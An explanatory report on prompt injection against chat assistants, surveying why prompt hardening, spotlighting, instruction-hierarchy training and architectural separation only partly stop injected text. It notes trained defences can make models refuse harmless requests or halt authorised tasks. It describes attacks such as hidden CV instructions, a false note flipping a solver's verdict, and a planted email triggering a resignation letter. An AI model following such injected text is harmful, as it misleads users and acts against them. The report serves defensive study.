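# Why prompt-based defences cannot fully stop injected instructions from taking over a chat assistant's replies

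## How outside text can take over an assistant's reply

Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places text in the model's input to make the model follow someone other than the people it should serve. Chat assistants are exposed to the attack because they answer from web pages, emails and files as well as users' messages, and strangers write much of that outside material. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how developers build these applications. Developers put their own instructions and untrusted content (anything an attacker could have written) in a single prompt, then treat the response as if a firm boundary had kept the two apart.

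### How a program assembles the input

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text coded as numbers, and computes how likely each possible next token is. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, says that training a model for chat doesn't change this process. The program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as system, user or assistant. A template then turns the list into one sequence, with control tokens marking the messages and their roles. In many models, the last marker opens the assistant's turn. If the developer leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

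OpenAI's documentation for its open gpt-oss models includes an example of a tool call. The sequence begins with a system message that holds dates and settings. The developer's message follows, with the standing instructions (the part most people call the system prompt) and a list of functions the model may call. The user then asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model continues the sequence with some reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request naming a function and its argument, then stops. An ordinary program runs the function and adds the result, 20 degrees and sunny, to the sequence as another message. The program then adds the marker for the assistant's turn and passes the whole sequence back to the model, which writes the answer. A retrieved web page or file can enter the sequence in the same way.

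The labels are supposed to rank text by authority. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's order of priority is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, summarises several vendors' documents and puts tool outputs, retrieved documents and web pages in a bottom tier with no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) says such text "should inform but not command".

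But the model learned the ranking in training, and no separate mechanism inside it enforces that ranking. At run time, the labels are just more tokens that influence the next prediction. In a database, by contrast, the engine can never interpret a supplied value as a command if the query is properly parameterised. In a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Ye and colleagues examined models' internal states and found that a passage's style can outweigh its label in how the model represents who is speaking.

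### Direct and indirect injection

Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the retrieved documents, tool results and other data. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as information. A direct injection puts the attacker's text in u, and an indirect injection puts it in some part of d. In both cases, the attacker wants a response that breaks the rules in s or defeats the purpose of u.

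Direct and indirect injections usually have different victims. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the operator's standing instructions, and the operator is harmed, for instance when a shop's support bot ends up recommending a competitor. *AgentVisor* (2026) defines an indirect injection as one in which the user's query is benign and an adversary has poisoned the content that the assistant retrieves, so the victim is the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The recruiter may see nothing odd because, as OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* points out, injected text need not be visible to people as long as the model parses it.

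Who wrote the text matters more here than where it appears in the prompt. A user who pastes a stranger's email into the chat has put untrusted content into the user message u, but is still the victim if that email contains an injection. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) count an attacker who adds text to an otherwise benign user message as a direct injector, though the person typing may be innocent. Researchers also define the related term "jailbreak" differently. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) use it for users who work against the model designer's intent, and "prompt injection" for a bad actor who works against the user's intent. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's safety training, and say a user who overrides an operator's instructions is committing prompt injection.

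A successful injection results in an instruction override, in which the model follows the injected text instead of its original instructions. (*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) uses the phrase more narrowly, for user messages that tell the model to disregard what came before.) Whether a sentence is an injection can depend on what the user asked for. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) give the example of a document that asks its reader to send the completed report to a certain address. That sentence is content to report if the user wanted a summary, but a legitimate command if the user told the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. A filter applied only to the document cannot distinguish between these cases.

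### Wrong actions and wrong replies

An override can make the assistant take a wrong action, such as calling a tool it should not call or passing the wrong arguments to the right one. It can also produce a wrong reply, where tool calls are unaffected and the harm is entirely in what the user reads. This report is about wrong replies.

Chang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of injected instruction using the example of an unpaid invoice that a user wants summarised. One instruction tells the assistant to pay the invoice, which adds an action the user didn't request. The other tells it to report a total of $50 when the invoice shows $500. In the second case the assistant still reads the invoice and then writes a summary, as the user expects, but the total is false. They call this "content-only manipulation", a category that also includes tampering with a tool's arguments, such as the account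 number in a payment the user did authorise.

Developers can guard against wrong actions with ordinary code between the model and its tools. This code can refuse a payment, require the user's approval or limit which functions are available, but it does not check the reply. Chang and colleagues observe that checking tool names and the order of actions cannot establish that the final response is correct. Removing tools does not fully protect the reply either. Kim and colleagues grade assistants by what they can do: those that only respond, those that also retrieve information, and those that change files or run commands. An assistant that only responds and retrieves information gives an attacker few actions to exploit, but it still writes its reply from whatever it retrieved.

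Attackers can achieve many goals by controlling only the assistant's reply. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing injections, gives its simulated attackers goals such as planting phishing links, promoting a product, telling users that their subscription has lapsed and faking a server failure. Each of these needs only a free-text reply, which the model words itself without a fixed format or a list of options. A reply is hijacked when an attacker has determined its content through injected text.

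### The narration step

A hijacked reply can be studied most clearly when everything behind the answer is known to be right. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, built such a setting around a solver, a program that decides questions in formal logic. First, a model translates the user's question into a logical formula. The solver then decides the formula and returns a result with a certificate, which is evidence that another program can check independently. Finally, in the narration step, a model turns the result into the answer the user reads. The certificate covers the formula and the solver's result, but it cannot cover the sentence the model then writes. They call this uncovered part the narration gap.

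Researchers had studied the translation and the solving at length, but Huang and Deng considered narration "essentially unstudied". They argue that the same gap exists wherever a model paraphrases a tool's output for a user. This probably includes weather reports and account balances. Narration can also go wrong without an attacker. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools had failed still stated a value, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt.

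There is no settled name for injected text taking over this step. "Narration gap" describes the opening that allows this, and "content-only manipulation" is too broad. The whole field lacks settled terms. Damianakis and Psounis count more than a dozen taxonomies built on incompatible principles, and none of the more than twenty public datasets they surveyed uses a standardised set of attack categories.

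An example adapted from Huang and Deng shows how a takeover happens. A user asks whether the formula "(x or y) and not x and not y" is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true or false for x and y makes it true. The last two conditions require both x and y to be false, but the first requires at least one to be true, so no choice works. A solver returns "unsatisfiable" and a checker confirms it. However, the assistant has also retrieved a note claiming that the result came from an out-of-date version of the formula and that the formula is in fact satisfiable. The note and the solver's result are now in the same token sequence, and the model writes its answer from both.

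Three replies are possible.

| Reply | What it gives as the solver's result | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable |
| Openly wrong ("compliant") | satisfiable | satisfiable |
| Stealthy | unsatisfiable | satisfiable |

The names "compliant" and "stealthy" come from Huang and Deng. The stealthy reply is stealthy in that it passes an automated check comparing the result restated in the reply with the solver's result. The openly wrong reply fails this check. A human reader may find the stealthy reply easier to catch, because it contradicts itself and someone who knows what "unsatisfiable" means could notice. The openly wrong reply is consistent throughout, so a reader without access to the solver would see no sign of the error.

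In the experiments, the contradiction was harder to see than in this toy case because the conclusion was one step removed from the result. The solver looked for a counterexample to some property of a system. "Unsatisfiable" meant that no counterexample existed, so the property held, and "satisfiable" meant that the property failed. A user who does not remember this rule can read a correct result followed by a false conclusion and not notice the error. The harm from a flipped conclusion is also clearer in the experiments, since the user may believe that a faulty design has passed.

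The note in the example makes a false claim about where the result came from, but gives the model no order to obey. One of the texts that Huang and Deng tested works in the same way, asserting only that a software fault had mislabelled the result. A system prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in a file therefore does not obviously cover a file that contains only assertions. The model also cannot disregard every assertion it retrieves, because it bases its answers on those assertions.

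### What the attacker controls, knows and cannot touch

In Huang and Deng's threat model, the attacker controls only some of the untrusted content that reaches the narration step, either a note beside the result or a comment inside the formula's own text. The attacker has no access to the system prompt, the solver's result, the checker or the model's weights, cannot run code, and gets a single turn. In the running example, the attacker is a person who can only edit one file that the assistant will retrieve.

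How to interpret a test of a defence depends largely on what the attacker knows. In a static attack, the attacker fixes the injection in advance without regard to the defence, while in an adaptive attack, the attacker revises it in response to the defence or the model's responses. Huang and Deng's adaptive attacker has read the hardened prompt (a system prompt that tells the model which content is untrusted and to ignore instructions in it) and writes a note to counter it. The adaptive attacker in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) instead queries the defended system for up to ten rounds, revising the attack after each response. The same benchmark includes attackers who refine a page against one system and then use it unchanged on another, which makes it a static attack on the second system.

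Nasr and colleagues go further and give the attacker a large computing budget, because they want to learn whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They also distinguish three levels of access, in which the attacker can see all of the model's internals, the probabilities it assigns to its outputs, or only the finished text.

These assumptions about the attacker seem plausible for a public product, because the attacker can open an account and test the injected text beforehand. This matters because someone who plants a note in a shared file will seldom see the reply it produces for another person. Huang and Deng add that attackers can often guess the wording of a defensive prompt.

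The usual measure of all this is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. For the solver example Huang and Deng define it as a probability. If σ is a particular injected text, then

asr(σ) = Pr[the reply's conclusion is the opposite of the true answer],

and for a whole class Σ of such texts the worst case is

ASR(Σ) = sup asr(σ), taken over every σ in Σ.

Experiments usually report the average success rate over the texts the researchers tried. A defender needs to know the success rate of the most effective text, because a real attacker will use whichever text works best. Nobody can try every possible text, so the highest rate found in a test is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the worst case. A low success rate for static attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Huang and Deng found that their fixed texts flipped the answer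 in most unprotected runs, which if anything understates the exposure.

A low success rate can also understate the risk when attacks are easy to repeat. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of hijacking at least one reply.

Scoring is also difficult. Huang and Deng required every reply to end with two fixed lines, one restating the solver's result and one giving the conclusion, so that a program could mark it right or wrong. Ordinary replies lack these lines. An attacker may want only a softened warning, an omitted figure or a link slipped into an otherwise accurate paragraph, and if only complete reversals counted as failures, those replies would be scored as successes for the defence.

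## The case for hardening the prompt

A hardened prompt lets a chat assistant keep answering in free prose, which is hard to score but is what people want. The developer only has to write a few sentences, needs no access to the model's weights, and can keep the same sentences after switching to another vendor's model. Nobody has to specify in advance what a correct answer looks like, so one prompt can cover both a question about a contract and a request to summarise an inbox. The case is stronger if most attackers are unsophisticated and rely on stock phrases, because a defence that stops those phrases then prevents most of the harm, even if a determined attacker still gets through.

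Tests with fixed attacks support this. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) cut the attack success rate from above 50% to below 2% on models of the time. Huang and Deng's hardened prompt cut flipped conclusions from 61% to 14%. Hines and colleagues used attacks that were about as simple as an injection can be. Each of their 1,000 documents contained a variation on an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword.

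### What each defence changes in the input

The simplest defence adds a warning to the system prompt. Hines and colleagues' version tells a summarising assistant to take no instructions from the document and not to change its task because of anything in it. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, includes a longer version in which the program puts the user's task in square brackets, tells the model to follow only the bracketed instruction, and adds a short reminder after every file or tool output. The reminder probably matters in a long session, because the original warning may be thousands of tokens back. A warning leaves the untrusted text unchanged and relies on the model to later apply a general rule to a particular sentence that may not look like an instruction. Hines and colleagues found that a warning alone made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model.

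Delimiters show the model where untrusted text begins and ends. The program puts a chosen symbol before and after the document, and the developer instructs the model in the system prompt never to obey anything between the two. The model then has to keep track of a boundary that may be several pages back. An attacker who learns the symbol can also type it inside the document, so that the text after it appears to be outside the untrusted section. Hines and colleagues point out this weakness and recommend stronger marking.

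Datamarking, a stronger form of marking from Hines and colleagues, runs through the whole text. The program replaces every space in the document with a special character, so that "minutes of the meeting" becomes "minutes^of^the^meeting", and the system prompt explains what the character means. Tokens throughout the document then show that the text came from outside. Hines and colleagues suggest a character that Unicode reserves for private use, since ordinary text should not contain it and the program can delete any existing copies. They also tried encoding the whole document, for example in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. This marks the boundary very clearly, but the model has to decode the document as it reads. GPT-4 did this reliably, while GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes and gave much worse answers. They call delimiting, datamarking and encoding together "spotlighting".

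Hines and colleagues designed spotlighting to show the model where text comes from, but *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers a different account of why it works. In the version described there, the program inserted a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. Experiments with the settings indicated that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection. If so, spotlighting works more by garbling certain commands than by labelling a source, and it might do little against a note that contains no command, like the one in the solver example.

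Sandwiching leaves the untrusted text unchanged and repeats the user's task after it, so the last instruction before the reply is the user's own. The method seems to rely on models giving extra weight to recent text, which an attacker can also exploit by placing an injection near the end of a document.

Unlike a warning, a marker or a repeated question, Huang and Deng's hardened prompt tells the model what to do when a document contradicts a trusted source. It labels the formula and any notes beside it as untrusted, and warns that they may contain "corrections" as well as instructions. It states that the solver's checked result is authoritative and that nothing in the formula or notes can override it, and tells the model to report only the conclusion that follows from that result.

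In the running example, the program replaces only the system message with this prompt. The input still includes the note's claim that the result came from an out-of-date formula, but the model now has a rule for settling the disagreement. Because "unsatisfiable" comes from the solver and "satisfiable" comes from a note, the model should answer "unsatisfiable".

A developer can use the rule only when there is a trusted result to name, such as one from a solver or a bank's ledger. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the page is the only source, and the developer can hardly call it both untrusted and authoritative.

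These defences are easy to write, but they can make the assistant worse at its job. Hines and colleagues found that datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks, including question answering and sentiment classification. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested two recent open models on multi-step tool use with no attack present. Sandwiching lowered the score of Google's Gemma from 57 to 33 on a function-calling benchmark, and that of Nvidia's Nemotron from 21 to 13 on workplace tasks. In the other tests, its effect ranged from a slight gain to a loss of eleven points, while spotlighting never lowered a score by more than about six. An assistant that only answers questions may lose less, since it has fewer steps to get wrong.

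### Training that gives the prompt more weight

All these defences depend on how much priority the model gives the developer's instructions, and training can increase that priority. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), vendors train models to favour higher-ranked roles because rules in prompt text are "neither stable nor guaranteed" against adversarial content. Training on ordinary chat data has a similar effect, since the assistant in those conversations nearly always obeys the system prompt. Such training changes the model's weights, so it isn't a prompt-based defence, and a developer who rents a model usually can't apply it. But it can determine how well a hardened prompt works.

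OpenAI's version is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained into GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model was meant to follow a lower-ranked instruction when it fits with the higher-ranked ones and ignore it when it conflicts. For compatible instructions, they split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages of different rank and trained the model to answer as if the system message had contained the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For examples with web pages, they used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach a second model to write injections that confused the first. They put these into search results and trained the first model to give its original answer anyway.

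In some cases they trained the effect of a hardened prompt into the model's weights. For tasks such as picking out the verbs in a passage, they generated answers using a system prompt that warned the model not to follow instructions in the text. They discarded the answers where an injection succeeded despite the warning, then trained on the rest with the warning removed. The trained model resisted attacks far better than a model that only had the ranking written in its system message. Adding that message to the trained model sometimes improved it further, so prompting and training can reinforce each other. However, the trained model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks.

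In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) separate instructions from data more strictly. The application passes them as two inputs, and a front-end program joins them with reserved tokens. The program also filters out any text in the data that imitates those tokens, which makes the boundary harder to forge than one marked by ordinary delimiters. Chen and colleagues then take a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, and train it on both normal examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data, where the right answer ignores that instruction. They consider ordinary instruction training a major cause of the vulnerability to injected instructions, because it teaches models to act on instructions wherever they appear.

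StruQ teaches the model to ignore every instruction in the data, whereas the instruction hierarchy lets it follow those compatible with higher-priority instructions. StruQ's stricter rule is simpler to train and test, but it could fail a user who wants the assistant to carry out the instructions in a document, which is sometimes a sensible request.

*SecAlign* (2024) turns the problem into a choice between two answers. For an input x that contains an injection, the training data include a preferred answer y_w, which responds to the real instruction, and a rejected answer y_l, which responds to the injected one. The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation, which minimises

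L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, σ is the logistic function, and the constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability over the rejected one, with both probabilities measured relative to the frozen copy's.

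*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adds two refinements. It places the injection at a random position in the data, and it has the frozen model write both answers, so training changes less of the model's ordinary behaviour. The finished model needs no more compute to run than the original. The recipe creates each injection by pasting the instruction from a second, unrelated training example into the data of the first. This trains the model to ignore a new task, but doesn't directly train it to handle a false figure planted inside the task the user asked for, as in the invoice example.

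Dhouib and colleagues found a side effect of such training. In one test, a user authorised a password change and told the assistant to finish without further help. The original model used its tools to fetch the verification code and completed the change, but the defended model stopped and asked the user for the code. It had apparently learned to avoid acting on anything in a tool's output, including legitimate guidance. Their alternative, RAISED, aims for

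B_θ(c̃) ≡ B_θ₀(c),

where c is a clean input, c̃ is the same input with an injection added, θ₀ is the original model, θ is the trained one, and B is the behaviour that follows. In practice, they train the model so that its predictions for each next token, with or without the injection, match those the original model made on the clean input. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistant tasks, Gemma completed 84.5% of tasks without an attack before training, 83.5% after RAISED and 77.3% after the Meta-SecAlign recipe.

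A user would want a chat assistant to give the same reply whether or not a stranger has tampered with the document, and the equation comes close to describing this. But Dhouib and colleagues use a looser test, counting two behaviours as equivalent if the user's task and the attacker's goal succeed equally often. They check both from the final state of the simulated environment, so they would miss a slanted sentence in the reply unless it also changed that state.

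### Finding attacks before outsiders do

OpenAI has continued to develop the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a procedure for narrowing down the acceptable replies. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let C_i be the replies that the instructions of role i allow, taking the roles in order from system to tool. Then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if that intersection is not empty, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise.

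A lower-ranked instruction applies only if some reply can satisfy both it and everything ranked above it. This rule resolves conflicts between instructions, but the note in the solver example contains only a false claim, so it imposes no constraint C_i. Ranking instructions does not by itself determine which sources the model should trust. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations by severity, but its scheme still does not cover false claims.

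Guo and colleagues train a model against a second model that writes attacks. Each training task has a high-ranked instruction, a gap for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks the reply. The attacker writes a message for the gap, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The attacks get harder as the model improves. To keep the model from refusing whenever a password comes up, the tasks also include harmless requests that look forbidden.

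After this training, GPT-5 Mini's scores in science and mathematics stayed about the same, but the quality of its chat replies, which hardening is supposed to preserve, fell slightly. Its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of users' stylistic preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The checking programs can check whether a reply leaks a PIN or contains a required word, but not whether a summary is honest.

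*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a larger loop for a deployed product, OpenAI's Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. While reasoning about an attack, the attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the draft, and repeats this several times before producing a final version. Outsiders don't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI expects its attacker to have an advantage over them.

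In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI retrains the agent against such attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed, and had already released one retrained model to all Atlas users. It also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context, so the process hardens the prompt as well as the model. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can add that technique to the process.

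The loop is better than a fixed list of known attacks because it keeps searching as the model changes. But OpenAI's post doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't judge how much the retraining reduced the risk. The loop also needs a way to recognise successful attacks automatically. That is easy when the record of actions includes a resignation letter, but it would be much harder when a summary leaves out an important warning.

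### The comparison with fraud

The companies that invest most in this approach do not promise to eliminate prompt injection. In the Atlas post, OpenAI compares prompt injection to online fraud, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and admits that guarantees are hard to give. It claims that continuing to search for attacks and retrain the model can make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly" and so reduce the harm people suffer. It hopes that users will eventually trust the agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security.

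Anthropic and Google have taken similar positions. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, Anthropic presented Claude Opus 4.5 as a major improvement but still called injection "far from a solved problem". It aims for a future without "significant" injection risk, a weaker goal than eliminating the risk. Anthropic reported that new safeguards roughly halved the attack success rate for an early version of its browser agent, to 11.2%, and it still warns of "inherent risks" on the help page for its Chrome extension. Google called injection an "open challenge" when it introduced safeguards for the Gemini agent in Chrome in December 2025, and promised layers of defence that would make it "difficult and costly" for attackers to cause harm. It had earlier listed adversarial training among its defences for Gemini. Google also uses the language of fraud. An outline of the Chrome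 post on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, includes a section on detecting "social engineering" of agents, and CyberInsider reported that a classifier checks for such attempts alongside Chrome's phishing protections.

*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the fullest version of the comparison with social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into giving something away. OpenAI observed that the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering. One example from 2025 was a plausible work email about a company restructuring. It asked the reader to collect an employee's details and claimed that the assistant already had authority to submit them. In testing with one particular user request, it worked half the time. OpenAI argues that filters usually miss such text because detecting it amounts to detecting a lie, often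 without the necessary context.

OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules, but expects that some customers will lie or make threats and that the worker will sometimes believe them. So the employer also caps refunds and has software flag suspicious messages. By the same reasoning, developers should train the model to resist manipulation, and should also limit the damage when it fails.

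The comparison fits the running example quite well, since the note works by sounding like it comes from someone who knows. But the remedy fits hijacked replies less well, because a cap on refunds limits what a deceived worker can pay out but not what the worker tells the next customer. In its analysis, OpenAI looks for untrusted content that could lead to a dangerous capability, such as sending data to a third party or following a link. A hijacked reply can give a wrong conclusion in an ordinary sentence without using any such capability.

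The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, a response to the Atlas post, rejects the comparison between prompt injection and scams. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and misplaced trust, and training can help people resist them. The article argues that prompt injection instead exploits a technical flaw in how language models work, so the vendor has to fix it. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

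The complaint about responsibility is hard to sustain against the later post, where the deceived worker stands for the model and the employer who sets the limits stands for the developer. The objection about the flaw itself is stronger. A company can't redesign its staff, but it can choose how to build its software, so the persistence of fraud does not show that this weakness must persist too. A story that fools one clerk also may not fool the next, whereas copies of a model share the same weights. An injection that an attacker has perfected on a private account may therefore work against many other users before the vendor finds it and retrains the model.

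## The case that no complete fix exists

Sceptics argue that prompt injection may not be fixed the way SQL injection was, because language models have no boundary between instructions and data that a fix could enforce, and because many attacks consist of claims that an assistant cannot check. SQL injection, a database attack that dates from the 1990s, also gets a program to treat outside text as a command, but programmers have repaired that flaw and the attack is now rare on websites.

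### Why the database repair does not carry over

Suppose a website looks up a customer's balance by name. A careless program pastes whatever the visitor typed into a query, such as SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '...', and sends the whole string to the database. The database has to parse the string to separate commands from values. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can end the name early, and the database will run the rest as part of the query.

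With a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately. It first sends `SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?`, which alone determines the operation the database engine will perform. The visitor's text arrives afterwards as the value for the question mark. The engine compares it, quotation marks included, with the names in the table and probably finds no match. The engine doesn't have to detect an attack, because nothing in the value can change an operation that is already fixed.

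David C argues that the successful defences against related attacks all separate instructions from data, citing ARM processors that tag memory by purpose. A language model doesn't settle which operation to perform before it receives the data, so a retrieved note can influence what the model does as well as supply material to work on. In David C's view, marking the data or training the model to prefer instructions only overlays a distinction on a technology that lacks one. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, since an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways.

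The comparison also fails because the database never has to interpret the customer's name, whereas an assistant that summarises a document has to let the document's meaning shape the reply. The assistant could safely pass the text through uninterpreted if it only had to quote it, but it can't summarise the text that way.

David C therefore prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. For example, a print service might be able to read every file on a shared computer. If a user who isn't allowed to open the payroll asks the service to print it, the service does so because its own permissions allow it. Programmers can fix the service by making it check the requester's permissions instead of its own. This requires knowing who made the request, and a model that has merged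 several people's text into one sequence has no reliable record of who wrote each part.

He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, mostly with ordinary code that limits what the system can do, and keeping language models out of uses that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule is easy to apply to tools. In a hijacked reply, though, the privilege the attacker exploits is the user's trust in the assistant. Applying the rule there would mean getting users to trust a summary of a stranger's email no more than they trust the stranger, which is hard to achieve when the assistant gives every answer in the same voice.

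David C writes in one place that the risk "can't be mitigated", but elsewhere says only that there is a "good chance" it never will be in the way SQL injection was. The cautious version fits his evidence better, since he describes how current models work and offers no proof about future ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, similarly called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem at a conference that year. He recommended containment until models and the software around them can enforce firm separations, which leaves open the possibility of a fix.

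### Attempts to build the boundary into the model

Developers could try to train or build a boundary between instructions and data into the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares this goal to computer memory that a program can either write to or execute, but not both, and lists it as a key research problem, with the qualifier "if attainable".

Existing role labels do not reliably determine which role a model assigns to a piece of text. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the label from the model's internal state. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. Across four open models, the probe still gave these messages a 76 to 88% probability of being user text. In a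 separate test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model represented the injected command least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it did so most strongly.

Training can improve on this. After Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions, it also resisted kinds of attack that they had left out of the training, including fake system messages. This is evidence that the model learned something more general than a list of known attacks. However, those attacks were not adapted to the trained model.

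Other researchers change the model's internal design. An ordinary model starts with the same embedding, a list of numbers representing a word, whether the word appears in an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, then trains the model on ordinary examples that contain no attacks. In the Llama 3.1 model trained this way, a probe could tell instructions from data perfectly from the first layer. Averaged over several models, attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. Apparently, a model can clearly represent the difference between instructions and data and still follow a command in the data.

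ASIDE also requires the surrounding program to specify which tokens are data. Zverev and colleagues suggest using it in an email client, where the contents of an email are always data. Their work does not cover general-purpose chat assistants that must determine for themselves which text is instructions and which is data. An assistant's program can mark a retrieved file as data, but it may not detect that half of a user's message is a pasted email.

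The most recent attempt, by Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, intervenes in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it computes the next one. A model has many attention heads, each of which weights the earlier tokens differently. Shilov and colleagues label every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template, and give each head a set of learned gates. The weight that a head puts on an earlier token j becomes

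ã_j ∝ σ(g) · exp(q·k_j / √d),

where q represents what the head is looking for, k_j represents what token j offers, d is the length of those vectors, and σ(g) is a gate between 0 and 1 for that head and that pair of labels. A head involved in following instructions can nearly close its gate to untrusted text, while others continue to read it. For a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, the method trains only 46,080 new numbers.

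The attack on the defended models used a small language model trained to write injections using only the target's responses. Its highest success rate was 97% against the open model GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against a version trained with SecAlign, and 10% against the version with gates. On Llama, the three figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. These are large improvements, but the attacker succeeded so rarely while training against the gated model that it had little to learn from, and a better-trained attacker might do better. An attack that used the model's internals needed about three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against the gated version as against the others, though outsiders rarely have access to a commercial assistant's internals. Still, the gates increase the computation an injection needs, whereas a parameterised query prevents a database from treating a value as a command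 no matter how much computation the attacker uses.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) gives a formal version of the missing-boundary argument, but it exempts designs that strictly forbid attention from carrying untrusted text into the model's control decisions. Learned gates are less strict because they never close completely, and some attention heads have to keep reading the untrusted text so that the assistant can use it.

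Most of these tests count an injection as defeated if the model doesn't obey it, so they cannot show whether the model treated the inserted text as data or ignored it. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined the replies themselves in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*. In one of their examples, the user asks for a list of the universities in a document, and the inserted text asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the insertion answers "California". A model that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The last two replies both count as secure, but only the one that includes Stanford completes the task.

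The benchmark has 1,168 cases covering translation, editing, extraction and counting. Its security score is the share of cases in which the model did not obey the inserted instruction, and its fidelity score is the share in which the model did not ignore it.

| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

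None of the 48 configurations did well on both security and fidelity. More reasoning before the answer raised security by up to 12.6 points on average but barely changed fidelity. The insertions were fixed in advance, so even the security figures are probably too high. Hermon and colleagues did not test the gated models, which might do better. Their results suggest that part of the apparent progress towards a boundary comes from models dropping suspicious text. A model that left the obligations out of a translated contract because they looked like commands would serve the user poorly.

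### False claims that contain no command

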